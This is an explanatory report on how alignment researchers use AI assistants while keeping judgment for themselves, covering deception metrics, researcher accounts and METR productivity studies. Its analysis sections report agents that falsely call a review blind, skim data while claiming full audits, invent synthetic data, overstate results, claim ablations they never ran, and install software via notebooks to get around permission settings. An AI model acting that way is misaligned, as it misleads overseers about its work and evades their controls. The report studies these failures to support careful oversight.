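# Using AI to speed up alignment researchers while humans keep the judgment

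## What does it mean to use AI in alignment research without delegating judgment?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Checking this takes research too, because a system can behave well in a test for reasons that do not carry over to ordinary use. Some researchers train language models and measure how they behave. Others study the computations inside the models that produce their answers. A smaller group works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an idealised agent.

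Many alignment researchers now use AI systems in their own work. In human-directed assistance, AI does parts of the work, while people choose the questions, judge the results and can explain why they accept them. Automated alignment research is at the other end of the range, with AI systems proposing, running and assessing the research with little or no human direction. Knowing who wrote the code isn't enough to tell which kind a project is.

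### The stages of a project

A project passes through roughly ten stages, though researchers constantly return to earlier ones. For example, they go back to the literature when a plot looks odd, or to the design when a run fails.

| Stage | What an assistant can do | What stays with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | List open problems, suggest variants | Whether the answer would matter for alignment |
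| Reading | Find, summarise and compare papers | Which results to believe |
| Forming a hypothesis | Generate rival explanations | What outcome would count against the favoured one |
| Designing the experiment or definition | Draft protocols, propose metrics and controls | Whether the quantity to be measured is the thing of concern |
| Coding | Write and debug training and evaluation code | Which tests the code must pass before anyone relies on it |
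| Running | Launch jobs, watch for crashes, rerun | When to stop or change the plan |
| Analysing | Compute statistics, draw plots, flag outliers | Which comparisons are fair |
| Interpreting | Offer alternative readings | What the result means and how strong a claim it supports |
| Writing | Draft and edit | What the authors assert under their names |
| Review | Point out errors and missing controls | Whether others should build on the work |

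In a theoretical project, the design stage produces a definition, and proving what follows from it replaces the experiment. An AI assistant can sometimes write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. This check confirms that the theorem follows from the definition, but someone still has to judge whether the definition captures what people were worried about.

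### Labour and judgment

Delegating labour means having an AI do work that a person would otherwise do. Delegating judgment means letting an AI decide what to study, whether a result is right or what it means, when no human has grounds for the decision beyond the AI's own assurance. Suppose a researcher has an agent write two thousand lines of evaluation code, then tests the code on a dozen dialogues whose scores she has worked out by hand. She has delegated labour. If she instead asks the agent whether the code is correct and relies on its answer, she has delegated judgment about the code, even though she chose the research question.

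A survey of research automation, *AutoResearch AI* (2026), bases its scale on much the same distinction. The scale runs from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where AI carries out research from end to end. At L1, AI helps with bounded tasks such as search and brainstorming. At L2, it does substantial parts of the work, possibly a whole pipeline, but people verify and accept the results. A system reaches L3 only when it produces credible science without routine human verification. The survey puts The AI Scientist at L2, even though it goes from idea to finished manuscript, because researchers still need to establish that its output is valid and new.

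Other scales mostly track who does the work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets out six levels of human intervention and cautions that these alone do not measure scientific merit. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rated its own AI research and development on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 to AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic rated 26% of that work in August as AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and none as AL5, full autonomy. A human can supervise a task without being able to catch a wrong result, so the 26% does not show how much judgment Anthropic's staff have handed over.

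Keeping the judgment with humans takes time. The time AI saves is usually measured as a speedup, the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so a speedup of 2 halves the time. This saving must be weighed against the verification cost, the human time needed to establish that AI-produced work is correct and means what it seems to mean. Value uplift measures how much more valuable a person's work is with AI than without it. It is usually based on people's own reports, and they tend to put it lower than the speedup.

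### One project, three arrangements

One small research question is whether a given method of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) reduces deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated conversations. In one task, a language model plays a seller who knows the true features of a house and wants a buyer, played by another model, to come to a showing.

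Deception needs a number before anyone can reduce it. The researchers compared four existing metrics, such as the share of the seller's utterances that a judging model labels deceptive, with a new one of their own, belief misalignment:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of true features, coded as zeros and ones, $b_0$ is what the buyer believes before the seller speaks, and $b_n$ is what the buyer believes after the seller's $n$ utterances. The bars add up the gaps between belief and truth across all features. Suppose the only feature is a garage, the house has none ($\phi = 0$), and two utterances move the buyer's belief in a garage from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. A positive score means the seller's utterances left the buyer further from the truth. A language model estimates the buyer's beliefs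 from the dialogue.

The choice of metric changes the findings. A bargaining game was the most deceptive of the researchers' four tasks when they counted deceptive utterances, but the least deceptive when they measured belief misalignment, which ranked a charity appeal first. To choose between the metrics, they had 20 people rate 60 dialogues. Belief misalignment correlated best with the ratings, at 0.79, against 0.58 to 0.74 for the others. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to reduce belief misalignment. It scored 0.11 on the house task, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, which is their headline reduction of 77.6%.

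A researcher redoing this work could use AI as a tool. She might ask a chatbot to explain the training algorithm, find older definitions of deception and write a plotting function. These are small tasks she could have done herself, more slowly. She runs the experiment and reads the output. The risk to her judgment is small, though a bad summary of a paper she never opens can still mislead her.

With AI as an assistant, she settles on the metric, writes down which result would change her mind, and gives the specification to an agent. The agent builds the simulated conversations, runs the training and returns a table. Her work then moves to questions that the table leaves open:

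- A seller who becomes truthful and a seller who becomes vague would both score lower than a liar. Which one did the training produce? She has to read transcripts to find out.
- Task reward, the measure of how well the seller does its job, fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice, and the spread across dialogues is indeed wide. It is still about a quarter, and it might be a symptom of vagueness.
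- The training pushed down the same metric that supplies the headline figure. She would want to see the other four metrics on the trained model as well. A related worry appears in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which lists as a limitation that one model, GPT-5.1, supplied a training reward and also did the evaluation.

An assistant can help with all of these questions, and may well raise them first. It can also catch simple errors. For example, Abdulhai and colleagues give the larger instruction-tuned Llama a score of 0.52 on the house task in one passage but 0.67 in their table, and the 235% increase they report elsewhere is consistent only with 0.67. The researcher still decides whether the answers are good enough to support the claim that deception fell.

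When AI works as an autonomous researcher, a person asks for a training method that makes models less deceptive and receives a paper. The system has chosen the metric, the baseline and the standard of success, and it may have chosen well. The code and the final 0.11 could be identical to what the assistant produced under direction, and a reader could not tell from the table that another metric would have ranked the tasks differently.

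### Approval without assessment

Somebody will probably still sign off on that paper, so the autonomous arrangement will look much like the assisted one on an organisation chart. But if that person would have approved the paper just as readily had the trained seller turned evasive, or had the scoring code contained a bug, then their approval was no evidence about the result, and the AI's verdict decided the matter. A person who approves work they cannot assess has delegated judgment, even if the formal procedure requires their approval.

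In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith uses "cluelessness" to describe people being unable to tell what to think about a type of AI output. He lists it as an evaluation failure separate from sycophancy, in which the AI plays to the flaws and biases of whoever evaluates it. (More commonly, sycophancy means a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the evidence warrants.) He uses "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. An organisation can reach this point without deciding to, by repeatedly approving work without examining it.

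One objection is that scientists routinely accept work they cannot assess, such as statistical libraries they have never read and contributions from co-authors in other disciplines. Carlsmith's distinction between output-focused and process-focused evaluation partly answers this. A person can judge a textbook by working through its claims (output-focused) or by looking at who wrote it and how the reviewers checked it (process-focused), and both provide real evidence. A researcher can therefore have independent grounds for accepting work without reading every line. For example, a researcher who has planted errors in earlier code and seen an agent find nearly all of them has some evidence that the agent's reviews are reliable.

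Process evidence is weaker for AI than for human colleagues, though. Carlsmith points out that we often have good reason to think a human researcher is honestly trying to produce good work, and that such reasons may be harder to find with an AI. The evidence also has to match the judgment at stake. A record of correct code is a poor reason to trust an agent's choice of metric. *Automation collapse* sets a similar condition for its most human-led version of automated safety work. People write the overall algorithm and AI systems fill in details, and the people must be confident that those details do not compromise the algorithm's safety. That confidence is hard to get, and for some details they may not get it.

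### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

Some kinds of alignment work involve more judgment than others. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the field into three types. Empirical alignment research is designing and running experiments on AI systems, given some idea of what to measure. Conceptual alignment research is theoretical or judgment-driven work on what alignment is, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes particular systems more aligned, for instance by auditing their training data or monitoring them during training. He compares empirical work to science and direct work to engineering.

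Surprisingly, he classes the design of metrics, benchmarks and evaluations as conceptual work, even though in current practice it is mixed in with experiments and, he says, is often the hardest part of them. Training an AI to do a job well is easier when something can check the result, and there is no such check for whether a metric captures the right thing. It is easy to imagine AI taking over the rest of empirical research but not this part.

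In the deception project, training the seller is empirical work, and deploying the trained model in a real sales service would involve direct work. Defining deception as leaving the listener further from the truth, rather than as saying false things, is conceptual work. The ratings from 20 people gave that definition some empirical support, but someone first had to decide that lay ratings were the right standard.

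Africa (2026), in the planning note *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, draws a similar boundary based on daily research work. He separates executing well-specified tasks from "formalization", which means turning a fuzzy concern into a precise question. His example is defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write an evaluation and be confident that it tests the right thing. He says an AI can propose twenty formalizations, but a person has to judge which one captures the concern.

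Carlsmith draws the line elsewhere, calling research conceptual when it can't be evaluated mainly by experiments or formal methods, so people must rely on thinking it through. Choosing a metric could count as conceptual or not, depending on how much later experiments can reveal about a bad choice. Cotton-Barratt's placement is safer for dividing work between people and machines, because a bad metric can go unnoticed through many well-run experiments. He adds that people might become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment, in which case optimising hard for the best available metric could give worse results than following their best guess about training.

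### Where the strategy came from

The best-known early statement is OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. It set out three lines of work: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help humans evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research. The third relied on the belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI help. Human researchers would therefore spend more and more of their time reviewing AI systems' work. The aim was to off-load "almost all of the cognitive labor" of the field. Earlier in 2022, Leike had coined the term "alignment MVP" for the kind of system this requires, an AI aligned and capable enough to do alignment research as well as human experts.

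In this report's terms, that is a plan to delegate nearly all the labour while human reviewers keep the judgment. It works only to the extent that the belief about evaluation is true. The authors recognised part of the difficulty. They warned that using AI to help with evaluation could amplify subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant, and conceded that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

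Smaller projects from the same period had more modest goals. *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*, which announced a 2022 survey of alignment researchers, describes plans for a model that would condense existing research into summaries or expand rough outlines into full forum posts. It also mentions a tool for brainstorming counterexamples and counterarguments. The follow-up post, *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, credits the non-profit lab Ought with pioneering work in this direction.

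The models of the time were not good enough for the larger ambition. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* recounts that OpenAI tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not that useful. Models have since become much better at execution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproduction is the part of the deception project that an agent could take over with the least loss. Reproducing the results would confirm the 0.11 but leave the question about the vague seller unanswered.

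## What do alignment researchers use AI for, and what do they report?

Only 22 people answered the 2022 survey of alignment researchers, so their answers are better treated as short interviews than as statistics. About half of them published mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They spent most of their time reading, talking with colleagues, writing and brainstorming, but individuals differed a lot. One respondent said coding and debugging took up 70 to 75% of their time on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Another spent 60% of their time thinking alone. Conversations with other researchers took up little of anyone's time, but people valued them highly. One person spent under 2% of their time on these conversations and still rated them the most valuable thing they did.

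The organisers described several imaginary tools and asked people to assume that they worked, which was a large assumption at the time of GPT-3. Many respondents strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher that would comment on their drafts. Research summaries also appealed to them. They were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum where GPT would write the posts and comments. One person asked for a maths specialist that would turn intuitive ideas into mathematics and try to prove things about them. Another warned that the proposed tool for expanding outlines into full posts should make clear whether an argument works, and not become a "Clever Arguer" that fills the gaps as convincingly as it can.

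In 2022, slow coding was one of several complaints among alignment researchers. Coding is now the task they hand over to AI most completely. With that change, the worry that AI will argue convincingly for wrong conclusions has shifted from essays to experimental results.

### Who is reporting

Most of what is known about current practice comes from individuals describing their own work. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described his habits to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published the post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* in April 2026. A third account comes from a fellow of MATS, a twelve-week programme that pairs new researchers with established mentors. From January to March 2026, the fellow worked under mentors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic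 and used Anthropic's Claude for all coding.

John Hughes, an independent researcher, and Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic, wrote the public post *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* when agents that could work alone on a codebase were still new.

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* should be read as a company statement. Goodfire does interpretability research commercially, and the post, written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, also promotes a free tool and invites readers to apply for jobs. It is still more open about failures than its promotional content might suggest.

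These accounts don't come from a systematic sample. They probably overrepresent enthusiasts, because a researcher who tried an agent for a week and went back to writing her own code has little reason to post about it. They may also overrepresent AI misbehaviour, because people who study it are more likely to notice it in their own assistants and write it down. The accounts are therefore good evidence that a workflow or failure exists, but not of how common it is.

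Reports of benefit can also conflate speedup with value uplift. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked about the two separately in its survey of AI use (METR, 2026).

### Reading the literature

Nanda thinks asking a chatbot to summarise a paper is too passive, because a reader who has only seen a summary can't easily tell whether they have understood the paper. He suggests asking the model for exercises and comprehension questions, answering them, and having it point out what the answers missed. He also often summarises the whole paper to the model in his own words, typed or dictated, and asks for corrections.

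Models may flatter the user when asked for feedback, so Nanda writes prompts that make honest criticism the way to please him. For example, he might tell the model that a friend wrote the text and will be sad if the criticism isn't brutally honest. This worked well enough that feedback on one of his blog posts included a section called "Slight Smugness". He puts the models at roughly the level of a junior person in a field, and points out that junior people aren't perfectly reliable either. That is a reasonable standard for someone learning a new area, but if the reader and the model misread a paper in the same way, the model's feedback won't reveal the mistake.

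For finding papers, Hughes and Perez recommended Perplexity, a search engine that uses a language model and cites its sources, and exa.ai, which searches the web by similarity of meaning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of the technical and safety features of AI agents on the market, used the research modes of three companies' assistants to draw up a first list of candidate agents, and human experts decided which to include. It also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 to find related work, and its authors then verified every citation themselves and judged whether it was relevant.

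They also reversed the roles. People filled in the catalogue's entries, GPT-5.2 searched for primary sources that might contradict them, and people then reviewed each correction it suggested. This is a good use of an assistant that makes mistakes, because people can reject a wrong correction in a few minutes and use the valid ones to fix existing errors.

The paper's statement on AI use gives no count of how many suggested papers were irrelevant or non-existent, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate. Such statements are also meant to assure readers that humans checked everything. Checking citations catches only the bad papers on a list. Finding a relevant paper that the search missed takes a second search or someone who knows the field.

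Some of what researchers need to know isn't written down. The MATS fellow had two good ideas, then learned from other fellows over dinner that people were already pursuing them. That work was unpublished, so no search tool would have found it. One respondent to the 2022 survey similarly doubted that tools for digesting large literatures would speed up alignment much, because understanding the half-formed ideas of a few people was harder.

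### Writing and running experiments

Hughes and Perez described AI coding at an early stage. They worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model that completes lines as the researcher types, rewrites highlighted code on request, and answers questions in a chat window. They already considered such tools essential. They were less impressed with Devin, an agent that takes on a whole task in a code repository and submits the finished change for approval. It cost $500 a month and once got stuck on a formatting check because it was using the wrong version of Python. They still expected automated research to look something like Devin.

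They also distinguished two ways of working, which affect how much an AI's coding errors matter. In "de-risk mode", the researcher writes rough code to find out quickly whether an idea has promise, using a notebook, a document that holds code next to its output. In "extended project mode", the team adds tests, code review and version control. Perez did about 75% of his work in de-risk mode. He used a notebook of about 50 lines to first try out many-shot jailbreaking, which gets a model to break its rules by filling the prompt with examples.

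Rough code that someone will soon rewrite seems like an ideal job for an AI assistant, and Hughes and Perez note that the rewriting often catches bugs. But researchers only rewrite the code for ideas that looked promising. If a bug makes a good idea look bad, the researcher drops the idea and nobody goes back to the code.

By early 2026 the MATS fellow was working with agents all day. Claude wrote the code, started training runs on rented machines and watched them from a terminal session that kept running when the laptop was closed. Renting 32 GPUs for half an hour costs about the same as renting two for eight hours, so the fellow switched to shorter runs on more GPUs and stopped waiting overnight for results. The fellow's own attention then became the limit. The fellow could manage two Claude sessions on separate experiments, plus one or two more for plots and small analyses. When the fellow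 tried to run four real experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws because no one was tracking any of them closely enough.

Researchers outside alignment describe much the same workflow. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel (2026) reports giving Google's Gemini Flash 3 a basic description of some machine-learning experiments and a few pointers to documentation. The model wrote and debugged the scripts and launched the jobs in fifteen minutes for under a dollar, work that would have taken him or a student a day or two. But the experiments were still running when he wrote this, so he praised the work before seeing its results.

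Goodfire found that agents built for software development needed different tools for research. Its main lesson was to give the agent a live notebook. An agent that works through scripts may spend several minutes loading a large model, hit a trivial error and have to start over. In a notebook, it can fix and rerun one cell while the model stays loaded. The notebook also leaves a readable record, whereas agents working with scripts tended to leave many near-identical files with confusing names. But notebooks also created a security problem, because when permission settings stopped agents from installing software in the usual way, some found they could install it through the notebook.

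Goodfire tested an early version of its agent, Scribe, on a question with a partly known answer. It gave the agent Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, along with the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features a person can try to interpret. Goodfire told Scribe only to find interesting features. Scribe picked out one that responds to ribosomal RNA, which researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported in the Evo 2 preprint. The result is encouraging, and this kind of test is a sensible way to learn how far to trust an agent. However, Goodfire doesn't discuss whether the language model behind Scribe could have seen the preprint.

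### Analysing the results

The complaints get much worse when the work involves interpreting numbers. The MATS fellow's best example is a blind review in which fresh copies of Claude were supposed to compare two datasets, one showing some behaviour and one without it, and guess what the behaviour was. The Claude setting up the review could explain well why blind review matters, but it frequently put the answer in the file name, where the reviewers could see it (something like "examples-of-sycophancy"), and then reported that the review had been blind.

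Claude also did badly at repetitive reading. When asked to check 150 responses for sycophantic behaviour, it often looked at fewer than a tenth of them. To judge whether a dataset showed a trait, it sometimes searched for words associated with the trait without reading the responses, then described the result as though it had done a thorough audit. The fellow's most useful defence was a small script that displayed the conversations in colour in the terminal, which made reading the data pleasant enough that the fellow actually did it.

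Goodfire's list of failures is similar, although it comes from a different team using earlier models:

- An agent that couldn't download a dataset made up synthetic data and plotted the trend it expected to see.
- Agents described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". (F1 combines how many of a classifier's detections are right with how many cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)
- A write-up might emphasise the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result.
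- When a bug produced 100% accuracy, agents tended to take it as a breakthrough.

In Greenblatt's experience too, AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He says this happens mostly on larger or harder tasks, on tasks that aren't straightforward software engineering, and where a program can't easily check the output. That would explain why the same researchers are pleased with the code but annoyed by the analysis, since a misleading summary is harder to spot than code that crashes.

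Three accounts that agree are stronger evidence than one, but they are not a broad test of the models on the market. The MATS fellow used only Claude, and Goodfire built the more autonomous version of its agent on Claude Code.

Greenblatt suggested to Transformer, in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, that reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, discourages a model from pointing out problems in its own work. The article also reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had failed to flag but identified immediately when asked directly. This suggests that the model can often find such errors but doesn't mention them unless asked, so it is worth asking for criticism separately every time.

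Goodfire uses "critic" agents to review experiments afterwards or watch them in progress. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. A critic can be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to settle whether a result is right. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan described agents that claimed to have done ablation studies (removing part of a model to see what changes) when the code showed they hadn't. His group is building agents that evaluate such work by rerunning it and testing whether the findings extend to new cases, but he says there are no tools yet for evaluating those agents.

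Interpretability researchers also use language models to write explanations of a model's internal features, thousands at a time. One team checked the explanations for 50 features of Google's Gemma 2 by hand and found that 38% had identifiable faults, such as being too broad or factually wrong. The team then built an agent that could test and refine its explanations, but it only matched the scores of the simpler pipeline. Human experts scored lower than both. The experts may have been worse at explaining the features, but the scoring method may well be missing something they care about.

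*Silent Revision* (2026) is an example of a more controlled use of AI in analysis. The policy paper measures undisclosed changes in AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how the companies will handle dangerous capabilities. The author defined the measure, collected the documents and wrote the codebook (the rules for classifying each commitment) before Claude helped to classify 710 commitments. Claude repeated the classification three times and recoded 249 disputed rows without seeing the earlier codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty units. The author settled every disputed row by going back to the texts.

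This approach addresses the weaknesses the MATS fellow described. The rules were frozen, so the model couldn't adjust them to fit the results, and disagreement between runs showed where a person most needed to look. The 461 undisputed rows are the weak point. All the AI coders were versions of Claude, so if they shared a misreading, they would agree on the wrong code. The author reviewed all the model outputs, so the accuracy of those rows depends on how carefully one person read them.

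### Brainstorming

When Nanda cares about a question, he asks all the best current models, then has one of them assess the strengths and weaknesses of each response and combine the answers. He says this works moderately better than asking once. He also has models answer, criticise their answer and redraft it, and he reads only the redraft. He stores these long prompts as shortcuts, so he can use them with a few keystrokes.

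In a narrower setting, Goodfire found that models proposed surprisingly good follow-ups to experiments that had just succeeded, which agents could then run in parallel. A model has much less to guess about when it starts from a result than when it faces an open question. Its wide knowledge also helps. A machine-learning specialist might see nothing special in Evo 2 treating the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA differently from others, but a language model will immediately recognize them as stop codons, which mark where a protein ends.

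The models lack the project's history. Goodfire points out that much of it is in old Slack threads and in people's memories of what they tried and gave up on. An agent without that history can easily suggest an experiment that has already failed.

AI has changed brainstorming more by making experiments easy to run than by suggesting ideas. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), used to explore a new idea by building a rough version himself or asking a student for a quick test. Now he gives the question to Claude Code and gets a first answer with almost no human effort and a few days of computing time. He can try an idea before persuading anyone else that it is worth their time.

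Agents could run more experiments in a week, but someone still has to notice when a test was a bad one. On the MATS fellow's team, the mentors did this. The team spent about five of its twelve weeks on small exploratory experiments and presented them to the mentors every Thursday. More than once, the fellow learned at these meetings that a full day's work had been doomed from the start.

Evidence that models supply important research ideas is thin. Raffel, relaying other people's impressions, said they were weaker at this than at running experiments, and he expected that to change soon. The nearest thing to an example comes from a test run at Goodfire, in which Scribe found a direction in a vision model's weights that could be used to prune the model and reduce unwanted memorisation. Goodfire called this surprisingly useful, but people had already decided what was worth doing, and Scribe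 found a way to do it.

### How this compares with science at large

For comparison, *LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 816 published authors in many fields, though the data are now rather old, as most responses came in January 2024. About 81% had used a language model in their research. The main uses were finding information and editing, which 49% and 45% did at least occasionally. Most had never used one to clean or analyse data (69%) or to generate data (73%).

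The alignment accounts from 2025 and 2026 show almost the reverse pattern, focusing on code and data and barely mentioning editing. Part of the difference is due to timing, since the agents these researchers rely on did not exist in usable form in January 2024. Selection also contributes. Liao and colleagues emailed 107,346 authors and received 816 usable responses, a rate of less than 1%, and people with strong feelings about language models, in either direction, were probably more likely to respond.

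A more recent survey suggests that the date isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic asked social scientists about their use of AI in 2026, and again 81% had used it in research. Only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week, even though the survey came about two months after a burst of public discussion of Claude Code. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in the subject, but a low figure is unlikely to help sell it. Alignment researchers who study language models can do nearly all their experiments in code, whereas social scientists may spend months recruiting participants or getting access to records, which coding agents do little to speed up.

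## How much faster does AI make research work when someone measures it?

Raffel estimated that Gemini had saved him a day or two of work. Most claims about speedup rest on similar guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. In early 2025, METR compared such guesses with measured times and found that people thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks from a project they had worked on for five years on average, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Fixing the tasks first matters because AI can otherwise increase the number of finished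 tasks just by leading people to split the same work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had forecast that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had also predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

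The slowdown result is now dated. METR (2025) called it a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and that setting was hard for an AI assistant because the developers knew their code very well and the projects had strict standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The gap of roughly 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates of how AI affected their speed and the measured effect is less dated. People with another year of practice may judge their own speed more accurately, but a researcher's sense of having saved time is still poor evidence of how much they saved.

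### Developers who would not give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The results that METR (2026) published in February are easy to misread, because METR writes of a "speedup of -18%". The number is a change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

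A negative value therefore means that AI saved time. The last column below converts the change into a speedup.

| Developers | Change in time | 95% interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than the table shows, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI would help most.

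More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably reduced participation too. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, in case the coin flip ruled out AI. The trial therefore missed tasks with a tenfold speedup. Another developer finished none of the tasks on which the coin flip had ruled out AI. Agents also made the timing less reliable, since people worked on something else while they waited and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

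An outside analyst, TFD (2026), estimated how much the missing tasks could matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found a 6% time saving across the whole sample. The saving rose to 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and to 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the high end of the sample, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD meant this only as a rough exercise, and the method probably can't produce a high enough estimate, because its largest effects come from tasks that developers were willing to submit, which didn't include the 20-hour task.

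In a progress report for the same month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure how much.

### Why speedup exceeds value uplift

Even perfectly accurate timing of tasks doesn't capture how people change what they do when they have a faster tool. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours of an eight-hour day on documents and four on pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), with or without AI. A document takes one hour either way, but AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The engineer's daily output therefore goes from 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request to 4 documents and 4 pull requests.

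METR supposes that the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, so that a pile of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other. There are then three reasonable answers to the question of how much AI helped:

- The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, a speedup of 1.67.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI and now takes 8, a speedup of 3.
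- The value of the day has gone from √3.2 (about 1.79) to √16 (exactly 4), a value uplift of 2.24.

An engineer who reports being three times faster is right about the tasks they did, but they did some of those tasks only because AI made them quick. The extra pull requests wouldn't have been worth writing if each had taken five hours.

METR calls the extreme version a "Cadillac task", a low-value task that a person takes on only because AI has made it quick. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, gives examples from the office, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Doing this in an afternoon instead of a month is a huge speedup, but it may make the paper only slightly better.

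The ordering in the example (old tasks lowest, value in the middle, new tasks highest) holds for people who divide their time well and know where AI helps them. The first trial is a reason to doubt that researchers know this. A researcher who overrates the assistant may spend more of the week on the work it seems to speed up, and end up with less value than any of these calculations suggest.

### What people say about their own work

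Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work and, separately, how much it increased their speed. It asked about value in three ways, for example how many copies of yourself, without AI, your team would have to hire to replace you. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording, and the median for speed was 3x. Respondents estimated that their value uplift had been 1.3x in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5x by March 2027.

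The gap is in the direction the engineer's day suggests, though METR had expected it to be wider. The value figures are shaky. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but didn't, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. When METR checked the seven respondents who claimed a value uplift of at least 10 on two or more questions, it found public work from only two, and was confident that both had overstated the change.

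The sample included 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, but METR's text gives no separate figure for the researchers. METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any subgroup. They know the early-2025 trial better than anyone, and METR leans weakly towards the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. It could also have made them overcorrect, or their work may offer fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, but if the first is, most other people's answers are too high.

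### An upper bound from 5,305 transcripts

For METR (2026), Amy Deng estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven METR technical staff had produced in January 2026. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI or guess their own speed. She estimated the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message, counting a window once even if several sessions were running. GPT-5 then read condensed transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. The time savings factor is GPT-5's estimate divided by the estimated time the person spent.

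The factor ranged from about 2.1 for one person to 11.6 for another, or from roughly 1.5 to 13 once Deng allowed for variation between days. She treats each person's factor as a soft upper bound on how much AI raised their productivity.

Cadillac tasks, which people wouldn't have done without AI, can inflate the measured speedup. For one staff member, they made up 3.5 of 8 pull requests and about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. Someone who is four times faster during four hours of coding, then spends four hours in meetings, has done 20 hours' worth of work in 8, an overall speedup of 2.5. GPT-5's time estimates were also probably too high. Deng compared them with 34 human estimates and found them typically within a factor of two or three, but usually higher. When she asked several staff how much faster they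 had been on particular days, all of them gave lower figures than her method did.

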